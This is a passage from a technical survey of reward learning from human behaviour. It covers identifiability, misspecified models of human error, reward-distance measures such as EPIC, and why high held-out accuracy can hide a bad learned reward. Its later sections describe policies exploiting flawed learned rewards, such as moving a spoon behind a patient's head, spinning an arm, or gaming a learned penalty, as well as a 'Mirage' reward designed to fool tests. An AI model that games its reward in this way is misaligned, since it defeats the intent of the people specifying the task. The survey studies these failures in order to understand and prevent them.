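On the wet floor, for example, where the chance of a fall is 10%, a score of 89,998 for a fall and −10,002 for a safe crossing also averages −2. At 11%, the average rises to 998. A penalty on large rewards would exclude these scores, but the penalty, rather than the data, would then determine the reward.

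Fu and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with this result because it assumes that the true reward depends only on the current state. Such a reward cannot give different scores to different outcomes of the same step, so redistribution is impossible. Logs from a single environment are not enough to confirm the assumption.

### Watching people in more than one environment

Data from a second environment can rule out rewards that fit the first. Suppose the log also covers a day when the hall door was shut. Pushing at the door and waiting both leave a person at the start, so the causal-entropy model predicts different frequencies for them only if their immediate rewards differ. Both score 0 under the true reward, and people do them equally often. With the shaped reward that gives 4.5 to "forward", the model predicts about 90 pushes for every wait, since e⁴·⁵ is about 90. One day's log with the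 door shut therefore excludes that reward, along with every other shaped reward whose potential differs between the start and the hall.

Skalse and Abate credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with showing that combining environments reduces the ambiguity in this way. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the idea to other kinds of data. Each demonstration or comparison, from any environment, is consistent with a set of rewards, and the feasible set is the overlap of these sets. More data can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it.

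How much it shrinks depends on where the environments differ. Moving a chair beside the desk would reveal nothing about the hall door. The method also assumes that people's reward stays the same, but a person who finds the door shut may be in more of a hurry than usual.

### Choosing robustly within the set

When no more data can be collected, most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss. If the robot has to plan in a new environment, the loss is how much less return it gets than the best policy there would.

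In the first section's detour example, suppose the data fit any tile score from −1.2 to −1. The detour then returns between 5.82 and 6.2, and the rug returns 6. The detour can return at most 0.18 less than the rug, and the rug can return at most 0.2 less than the detour, so the detour is the robust choice. The cautious robot in the section on ensembles would take the rug, because it compares the lowest returns instead of the largest losses.

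Lazzati and Metelli tested their approach on a small simulated three-lane road. Alice values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and the program has to estimate how much more she would gain from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, were consistent with any difference between −0.62 and 1.02.

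The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the feedback does not show which way Alice would rather steer. The robust method limits the error and gives its maximum size, so the engineer can see that more data is needed.

The paper's algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another, in environments with a finite number of states. The data and computation it requires grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Planning for a robot arm with a reward network would require a different algorithm.

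### Preferring simple rewards

Another way to choose within the set is to assume that the true reward is simple. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to rewards that change over time, as when someone explores, gets thirsty and then wants to go home. In this setting the feasible set is especially large. Under the causal-entropy model, one can pick any value for every state at every time step and calculate a reward that explains the behaviour:

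rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)] + νₜ(s)

Here ν holds the chosen values. On their grid of 25 cells with 50 time steps, that leaves 1,250 numbers free.

Shehab and colleagues propose two assumptions for narrowing the set of possible rewards. The first is that the reward changes as few times as possible. Their program starts at the end of the run and works backwards, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain it. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes. The second is that the rewards at all time steps are weighted sums of the same few features, which the program has to find. If each time step's reward forms one column of a table, the number of features is the table's rank. Minimising a rank is hard in general, so the program minimises the sum of the table's singular values instead.

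In tests with rewards that changed five times, the program found every change when given either the expert's exact action probabilities or 8 million trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. With too little data, it produced a reward simpler than the true one. Even 200,000 trajectories is far more than people could supply by demonstrating a task to a robot.

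They also tested whether rewards learned on an open grid transferred to one with barriers and one with sticky cells. The table shows how well the resulting policies predicted the behaviour of an expert with the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Trained on the reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
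| Trained on a reward with gradually drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Trained on a maximum-entropy reward that never changes | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The reward with few features transferred almost perfectly. Both rival rewards did worse on the grid with barriers than reusing the old policy, so an inferred reward can transfer less well than a copied policy if the wrong one is chosen from the feasible set. But the test favoured the new method, because the true reward had only two features and the program was given the expert's exact policy. If a person's preferences depend on many things, assuming that the reward has few features will select a reward that fits the training data but omits some of those preferences.

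## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

The previous section mostly assumed that the engineer knows how people turn a reward into behaviour. In practice the engineer has to guess this rule too. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a program cannot infer both the rule and the reward from the log, and so cannot work out both what people want and what mistakes they make, even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations.

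### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases, so the observed policy is π = p(R). Their argument has five steps:

1. Suppose the robot can already predict what the person would do in every situation. More observation then cannot help, whereas data from a second environment can rule out some shaped rewards.
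2. Every reward fits the policy. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.
3. Preferring simple explanations does not remove the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Applying p to R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. Several useless pairs are almost that simple, because a few lines of code can build them from π.
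4. A reward and its opposite are about equally simple. If p and R fit, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p.
5. The right pair is probably more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are errors.

The table shows three useless pairs for someone who always takes the tiles.

| Reward | Planner | What a robot with this reward does |
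|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Takes the tiles whatever the reward is | Anything, since nothing matters |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for other actions | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copies the person, mistakes included |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for other actions | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Avoids whatever the person does |

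Steps 2 to 4 are proofs, but steps 3 and 4 depend on the programming language, because one could contrive a language in which the right pair has the shortest program. Preferring simpler programs still fails to identify the right pair when simplicity includes running time as well as length.

Step 5 is a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people would have to include many such details. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and may change their minds about it. But even without step 5, step 4 means that the robot cannot tell a goal from its opposite.

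### Adding assumptions or known goals

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the engineer has to add *normative assumptions* about what roughly rational behaviour looks like or which rewards are plausible. Observation alone cannot supply them. People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

In the Boltzmann model, reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The engineer can't tell from the data which signs are right, and so has to assume that β is positive. Few people would object to this assumption.

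The engineer might also look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a full house at poker, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. The same action therefore fits two opposite rewards. If Alice were a program, the engineer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but for a human Alice, the engineer would first have to know what the relevant states of her brain represent.

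Another reply is to collect data in which the experimenter knows the reward, as in β calibration and Supervised Reward Inference, so that behaviour provides evidence about the planner alone. Even then, the same data would fit a planner that pursues assigned goals sensibly but acts against private ones.

Some assumption about people is therefore unavoidable, and any usable one will be partly wrong. How much this matters depends on the kind of error.

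### What each standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how people can depart from each standard model without making the inferred reward wrong. They assume unlimited data and finite numbers of states and actions. The inferred reward passes their weaker test if it has the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter test if it ranks all policies in the same order.

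| Assumed model | Departures that leave the best policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best ones are the most likely | A wrong β |
| Causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy, and some others with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

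Suppose someone takes the tiles on 80% of trips and, when distracted, picks the rug or the gap at random. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly infer that the tiles are best. It will also infer that the rug and the gap are equally good, although in the first section's kitchen the rug returns 6 and the gap 5. This mistake has no effect until something blocks the tiles and the robot has to choose between the other two.

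The disagreement between the two noisy models, seen earlier in the branching corridor, can make a robot infer the reverse of a person's preference. Suppose one door leads to two routes that each return 2.1, and another door leads to a single route that returns 2. A person who follows the Boltzmann model for single actions compares the best return behind each door and takes the first door 52.5% of the time. The causal-entropy model adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the first door's value because it leads to two equal routes. A robot that assumes this model would expect the person to take the first door more often than that if its routes were better. It therefore infers that each of them is worse than the single route by 0.59, although each is better by 0.1.

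None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or wrong dynamics, even under the weaker test. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although Skalse and Abate had earlier expected it to give one.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can give the inferred reward the wrong sign. Suppose that entering a corridor gives a person a reward of 900 at once and −1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel. The person also mildly dislikes the corridor, which adds a reward of −1 on entry, so in 27% of cases they choose it over an alternative worth 0. A robot that knows the two large rewards but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 calculates their total as 900 − 910 = −10. To explain the 27%, it has to infer a reward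 of +9 for entering the corridor, when the true reward is −1.

With larger amounts, an even smaller difference in the discount would produce the same error. Skalse and Abate proved that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible on the distance scale from the previous section, where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the opposite ranking. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee of 0.5 would be of little use. The same holds when the assumed dynamics are slightly wrong. Engineers usually choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and people may not have a single one. Skalse and Abate note in their later synthesis that behavioural research suggests people discount *hyperbolically*, with a steep drop for short delays and a gentler one for long delays.

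These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Few deliveries involve large amounts that happen to cancel. An engineer could exclude such rewards in advance, but would have to be sure that the true reward is not among them.

Skalse and Abate also proved that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the behaviour itself can almost completely reverse the inferred ranking. With two routes and β = 1, someone who prefers the tiles by 0.01 takes them 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers the rug by 0.01 takes the tiles 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to confuse the two. This is the largest possible error on their distance scale, which does not include the strength of preferences. If the person really has almost no preference, the mistake does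 them almost no harm. However, near-even choices may also reflect a strong preference and a low β.

### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion for rewards described by a list of parameters θ. They measure the error in the behaviour model by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average over the person's actions of

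log(true probability of the action / assumed probability of the action)

If someone takes the tiles 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. It would be zero if the model predicted 70%.

Hong and colleagues' first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of the human and any set of demonstrations. For any limit on the divergence, however small, they can construct a hypothetical person who stays within the limit in every state and for every reward, but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error in θ exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate values of θ.

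In a simple version of the construction, a person chooses a single action, the height at which to carry a cup, from 0 to 1. The reward for height a is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ), so a higher θ favours carrying the cup higher. The person follows the Boltzmann model with one exception. If their θ is below 0.001, they greatly overvalue a narrow band of heights around 1, which multiplies the probability density there by a billion. If the band is narrow enough, they almost never choose a height inside it, so the divergence stays tiny. But if the log contains only one demonstration, at height 1, the robot infers a θ near 1 when the true θ is near 0.

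The demonstrated height is the person's most likely one only in the sense that the probability density peaks there, and they would hardly ever produce this log. The construction also places the quirk exactly where the demonstration happens to be. The construction rules out a universal guarantee, but it gives little reason to expect such errors from real people.

The second theorem limits the error when behaviour depends on the reward in a well-behaved way:

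average of ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour responds to θ. For every state and action, the log-probability of the action must curve downwards in θ by at least c everywhere, a condition called *strong log-concavity*.

With unlimited data, the robot picks the θ that gives the observed actions the highest average log-probability. At the true θ, the assumed model's average log-probability is D lower than that of the person's actual action probabilities. No θ can score higher than the actual probabilities, so the robot's choice scores at most D higher than the true θ. If the true θ is at distance d from the robot's choice, then it must score at least cd²/2 lower because of the curvature. So cd²/2 is at most D, and d² is at most 2D/c, which gives the bound.

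Suppose people choose only between the tiles and the rug, and θ is the difference in return. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of taking the tiles. If θ lies between −1 and 1, c is about 0.20 and 2/c is about 10. For a person whose true θ is 0.41, the model predicts 60% tiles, but suppose that out of habit they take the tiles 70% of the time. The robot then infers a θ of 0.85, an error of 0.44. The theorem's limit is 0.47, which is quite tight. If θ can range from −3 to 3, c falls to 0.045 and the limit rises to 0.98. The limit is higher because when people are nearly certain to choose one route, their behaviour hardly changes as their preference gets stronger, so it provides little evidence of how strong the preference is.

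Log-concavity can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best action if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could therefore have a low or a high θ, and a small change in the model of the human might move the robot's estimate from one to the other.

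The condition also fails for the weights of an ordinary reward network. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives different weights but exactly the same rewards, so the log-probability has at least two equally high peaks. A strongly log-concave function has only one. The theorem may still apply when the reward has only a few weights on fixed features.

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between rewards. Doubling a reward moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A very small reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

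### Tests with simulated and human errors

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship between the divergence and the error in the inferred θ in three small grid worlds. The unknown θ was the reward for reaching a goal. Its true value was 3, and a safer waypoint was worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. One group of simulated people underestimated this chance, and another cared too little about later rewards. In both groups, the error in the inferred θ stayed small when the divergence was small.

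They also used the size of a person's false beliefs to derive an upper limit on the divergence, but it is too loose to be useful. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and the discount of 0.98 used in these worlds, the limit is 75,000 times the error in the transition probabilities. For someone who believes the chance of a wrong move is 20%, the limit could be as high as 15,000. The experiments are better evidence that moderate false beliefs do moderate harm.

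Further tests used Lunar Lander, a spacecraft simulation in which the robot had to infer the landing pad's horizontal position. The results were similar for simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning. Ten people then flew a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all ten people and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then changed the robot's model of the human step by step from near-optimal flying towards this policy. The error in the inferred position fell smoothly as the model improved.

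In all these tests the robot had to infer a single number, so the inferred reward could not contain shaping or large amounts that cancel out. That largely explains why the results look so much more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems, which allow any reward function. Improving the behaviour model is likely to help when a few well-chosen parameters describe the reward, but the tests provide little evidence that it helps when the reward is a large network.

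### The short-sighted walker

People's errors can also make their behaviour more informative. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people by changing one part of the value calculation at a time. Some overestimated their control over chance events, some were too optimistic, some feared losses more than they valued gains, and some planned only a few steps ahead.

One example is a walker on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes. One square offers a reward of 4 and another offers either 0 or 1. An optimal walker detours around a hole to the larger reward in both cases, so the path doesn't show what the smaller reward is worth. A walker who plans only five steps ahead walks toward the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. A robot that knows about this short planning horizon can therefore tell from the path whether the smaller reward is 0 or 1.

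A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality can draw the wrong conclusion from a similar path. When the walker goes to the nearer reward, the robot infers that this reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. But a walker who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't take the distant reward into account, so the path would be the same even if that reward were worth far more.

Chan and colleagues found the same benefit in a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards. Identifying the right one with certainty would provide ln 4, or 1.386, units of information. The similarity scores in the table come from a separate inference method, and a score of 1 means the inferred and true rewards point in the same direction.

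| Planning horizon of the driver | Information gained | Similarity to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards, so the robot learned almost nothing about which reward a driver had. With shorter horizons, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake instead, and the robot could learn more about their reward from this worse driving.

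In 20 small random environments, a robot that knew the exact kind and degree of a human's error could infer the reward better from the flawed behaviour than from optimal behaviour. This held for at least one setting of every kind of error except a distorted view of gains and losses. When the robot instead assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Knowing the kind of error but not its degree was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. A robot that confused two forms of short-sightedness also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

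This fits Hong and colleagues' results, in which errors in the reward were small only when the model was close to the person's behaviour. A Boltzmann model is far from the behaviour of a very short-sighted person. Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in their study, each with a single kind of error, while real people probably combine several.

### Options the person never had

The robot can also be wrong about the choice set, which is everything the person could have done. Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors into five kinds and simulated each in four grid worlds containing lava. They measured *regret*, the return lost compared with inferring the reward from the correct choice set. The median regret was zero for every kind, so most of these errors did not affect how well the robot performed.

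One kind of error about the person's choice set was much worse than the others, with an average regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. It occurs when the best option exists only in the robot's version of the choice set and the person also has options that the robot doesn't know about. The two most similar kinds had average regrets of 0.23 and about zero.

In one such case, the person could choose between two bad paths and took the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot's model of the person's choices left out the other path and wrongly included several that were shorter and crossed less lava. The chosen path was the worst option in this model, so the robot inferred that the person prefers long paths and lava, the opposite of the truth.

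Other errors cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is zero if the person would pick the same option from the real choice set as from the one the robot assumes, and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few. In their simulations, robots tended to be overconfident when they assumed too few options and underconfident when they assumed too many.

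They suggest that engineers err towards a large choice set, which makes the reversed inference less likely. But a large set can still do harm. In the earlier example of people who take "goal" to mean the end of the path, the robot's set included every path the person considered plus one that avoided the lava, and the regret was 0.67.

### Learning the errors from data

Knowing what kind of error a person makes helps a lot, and a program might be able to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They replaced the fixed behaviour model with a *differentiable planner*, a neural network that takes in a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Backpropagation can use the difference between predicted and observed behaviour to adjust either the network's weights, which represent how the person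 plans, or the input reward.

One algorithm trains the planner on tasks with known rewards, freezes the planner's weights, and then adjusts the reward in each new task until the predicted policy matches the person's. The other algorithm works without known rewards. It first trains the planner to behave like a roughly rational agent, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour across many tasks.

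Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to the second algorithm, because a planner and a reward with both signs reversed would fit the person's behaviour equally well. Starting near rational behaviour makes the algorithm more likely to find a sensible planner and reward. This starting point is a normative assumption, and it helps less the further the person is from rational. Both algorithms also assume that the person makes the same kind of error in every task.

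According to Chan and colleagues, learning the person's errors had very little advantage over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the planner network, which was less reliable than exact planning. An imperfect network adds its own planning errors to the person's, and the program may adjust the reward to compensate for them. Hong and colleagues cite the study as evidence that it is difficult to learn general biases without prior knowledge.

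### People who differ from one another

A behaviour model can describe each person well and still fail when a group's data is combined. Suppose half the people in an office take the rug on 90% of trips and the tiles on 10%, and the other half do the reverse. The combined log is split evenly, so a Boltzmann robot with β = 1 infers that the two floors are equally good, even though each person's rewards for them differ by ln 9, or about 2.2.

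The engineer can fit a separate reward to each group, even without knowing who belongs to which. The probability of one person's log is then

P(log) = w₁ P(log | R₁) + w₂ P(log | R₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the population. The program alternates between estimating each person's group from the current rewards and refitting the rewards to these estimates.

How well this works depends on how different the groups are. In the office, one trip over the tiles raises the odds that the person belongs to the group that prefers tiles by a factor of nine. If the groups chose their preferred floors only 60% of the time, taking the tiles on six of ten trips would raise those odds by a factor of only 2.25. With groups this similar and few trips per person, the program would put many people in the wrong group.

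Groups can also differ in their errors rather than their goals. If only newcomers hold the false belief that the tiles are slippery, a program that gives both groups the same behaviour model will keep sending newcomers' coffee over the rug after they have learned that the tiles are safe. Pooling has the opposite risk of hiding differences between people. Hong and colleagues' single policy for ten pilots averages over any differences in how they flew, so their test does not show how well the inferred reward would suit each pilot.

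Even learning the correct reward for each group does not determine which one the robot should use when it serves both. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning does not settle whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. If someone who prefers the rug and someone who prefers the tiles are waiting for the same pot of coffee, the engineer has to decide how much weight to give each person's preference.

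## Testing a learned reward, and why high accuracy can mislead

A wrong model of the human can lead a network to learn a wrong reward, but the network can also learn one from correctly labelled data. An engineer therefore has to test the reward before a robot acts on it. Four tests are common, and a bad reward can pass each of them.

| Test | What the engineer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
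| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Checks how often the network gives the better of two new trajectories the higher return | Errors on behaviour unlike the test data |
| Distance to the ground-truth reward | Compares the outputs of the two functions on many transitions | Errors on transitions outside the sample |
| Inspecting the inputs | Measures how the output responds to each input | Errors in situations nobody inspected |
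| Retraining | Freezes the reward, trains a new policy on it and judges the behaviour | Errors that only matter in other environments |

Accuracy is the cheapest test. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) refines it to allow for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. Without ties, an accuracy of 97% gives a coefficient of 0.94. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) relies on this coefficient instead of retraining, because training any policy in its environments takes a lot of resources. It argues that the coefficient is a strong test if the trajectories are numerous and diverse enough.

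The most direct test is to train a new policy on the learned reward, and the expected value difference described earlier is one version of this. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out two weaknesses. If the new policy behaves badly, the learning algorithm may be at fault rather than the reward. If it behaves well, the reward may still be wrong about everything except the best option, which matters once that option is unavailable.

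### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, without training a policy. Their distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently at random. Take the start, hall and desk example from the section on identifiability, and suppose that each place is equally likely to be drawn and that any step ending at the desk earns 1. The original rewards for the two steps were 0 and 1, and the shaped ones were 4.5 and −4. After this step, both versions give −0.33 and 0.67.

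The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much return a robot loses by optimising the wrong reward, even under new dynamics:

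loss ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if either reward's best policy often makes transitions that are rare in the sample. In a grid of 25 cells with four actions and a uniform sample, K can reach 2,500. With a discount of 0.9, the bound at a distance of 0.01 is then larger than any loss a policy could incur. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to sample widely than as a guarantee.

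"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tests EPIC in Fu and colleagues' maze, where a point has to get round a wall. The distances below use transitions from a policy that acts at random.

| Reward | EPIC distance to the true reward | True return of a new policy |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Network trained on true rewards | 0.04 | −5.5 |
| Network trained on comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 |
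| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards earned good returns (−5.4 and −5.1), so only the distance and the retraining test showed that the rewards were bad. Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to fool such tests. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random runs rarely reach that spot, so the distance computed from them is small. The distance rose to 0.40 when they mixed random and expert runs, because some runs then got round the wall and wandered.

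Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it also compares rewards on impossible steps, such as a jump from the kitchen to the desk. This is deliberate, since a step that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But a trained network has never received such inputs, so its outputs for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) reports that this can make EPIC rank a worse reward above a better one. On a simulated reaching task, policies trained on two learned rewards earned returns of 82.3 and 32.8, yet EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182.

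Their own distance, DARD, draws next states from a model of the dynamics. It ranked the two rewards correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064. That is a small difference for such a large drop in return, so DARD seems better suited to ranking rewards than to deciding whether one is good enough. It also assumes the dynamics will stay the same, and it is unreliable where neighbouring states have nearly the same reward.

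In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also remove redistribution over next states, so their distance treats the two wet-floor rewards from the section on identifiability as equivalent. They proved that this distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, so a small distance guarantees similar behaviour, while a large one means that optimising the wrong reward could do real harm. Like DARD, STARC applies to one set of dynamics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to data that covers few of the possible transitions. Such distances suit datasets that contain ground-truth rewards, as Yu and colleagues note, but an engineer inferring what a real person wants has no ground-truth reward to compare against.

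### Accurate networks and failed robots

Tien, He and colleagues showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) that held-out accuracy can reveal little about a learned reward. They trained policies on the true reward for three simulated tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They then made these policies act at random for 0% to 100% of the time, which produced 324 trajectories of varying quality, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. The reward networks received every quantity needed to work out the true reward, along with some irrelevant ones.

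For the test, Tien and colleagues used 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories. They then trained a new policy on each learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor reinforcement learning does not explain these failures. The learned feeding reward gave the policy trained on it a return of 277 and the successful policy only 124, so training had found behaviour that the network scored highly. This comparison is a useful general check. In a simulated running task, the policy trained on the largest dataset also did badly, but the learned reward gave the successful policy a higher return, so the failure came from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

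Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate at feeding from 6% to 60%, but at reaching only from 4% to 10%, and at scratching from 0% to 1%.

### The spoon behind the head

The feeding network's inputs included the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which is negative when the spoon is in front of the face and positive when it is behind. A correct reward depends on the distance between them, whatever the sign. But nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where a higher signed difference also means a shorter distance.

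Suppose the correct reward is minus the distance in centimetres between the spoon and the mouth, and the network outputs the signed difference, the spoon's position minus the mouth's. Ten centimetres in front of the mouth, both give −10, and at the mouth both give 0. Ten centimetres past it, the correct reward is −10, but the network gives +10. The new policy therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Held-out comparisons could hardly reveal the mistake, because they came from the same kind of trajectories as the training comparisons.

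The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. In the training data, joint speed correlated slightly with high reward, and the network had given speed a small positive weight. The comparisons contained only moderate speeds, so this weight had little effect on accuracy. Spinning the arm made the speed very large, which made the learned reward very large too.

### Four things that make it worse

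Tien and colleagues then found that removing *irrelevant inputs*, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policies, and that each additional irrelevant input made the policies worse. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, because the signed difference is a relevant input that the network used incorrectly.

Larger networks were not reliably better. Performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset, and on the smallest datasets larger networks did worse. In one comparison, a network with three layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data, with EPIC distances of 0.21 and 0.23. On the states that the new policies visited, the larger network's distance was 0.71 and the smaller one's was 0.60. A distance of 0.71 means that the larger network's reward was uncorrelated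 with the true reward on those states.

*Noisy labels* lowered success while accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues simulated people who chose by the Boltzmann model with β = 1, paid less attention to the early part of a trajectory, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The Boltzmann labels follow exactly the rule that the Bradley-Terry loss assumes, and fewer than 3% of them were wrong, but the resulting policies were still much worse than those from error-free labels. Some networks with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

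*Hidden causes* hurt performance most in the feeding task. When the network's input left out the food, the network gave more weight to the spoon's distance from the mouth and to irrelevant joint movements. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4% of the time. In the same tests, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the network's input included everything relevant. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the robot could do the task without it, but the network needed it to learn what people were judging.

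Even without these problems, the network never learned to reward scratching, which requires touching the right place, moving far enough from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

### What optimisation does to small errors

All these failures have the same cause. An accuracy test averages a network's errors over the test data, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the highest score anywhere the robot can go. Suppose a network scores a thousand spots in an office and gets them all right except one corner that nobody has visited, which it scores at 50 instead of 0. Hardly any test comparisons involve that corner, but a robot that practises long enough will find it and stay there. The Mirage reward works this way, and Supervised Reward Inference had the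 same problem where its labels missed a region.

Scoring good behaviour too low usually does less harm than scoring bad behaviour too high. If the network scores one good route too low, the robot can often take another. *FOUNDER* (2025) reports that, for training policies on learned rewards, avoiding high scores for bad behaviour was far more important than recognising all good behaviour.

Penalising the robot for leaving the training data is an obvious response, but it made performance worse when Tien and colleagues tried it. They trained a second network to estimate how far the robot's behaviour had moved from the comparisons and subtracted this estimate from the reward. The penalty was also a learned function with its own errors, and the policy appears to have exploited those too.

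### Looking at what drives the output

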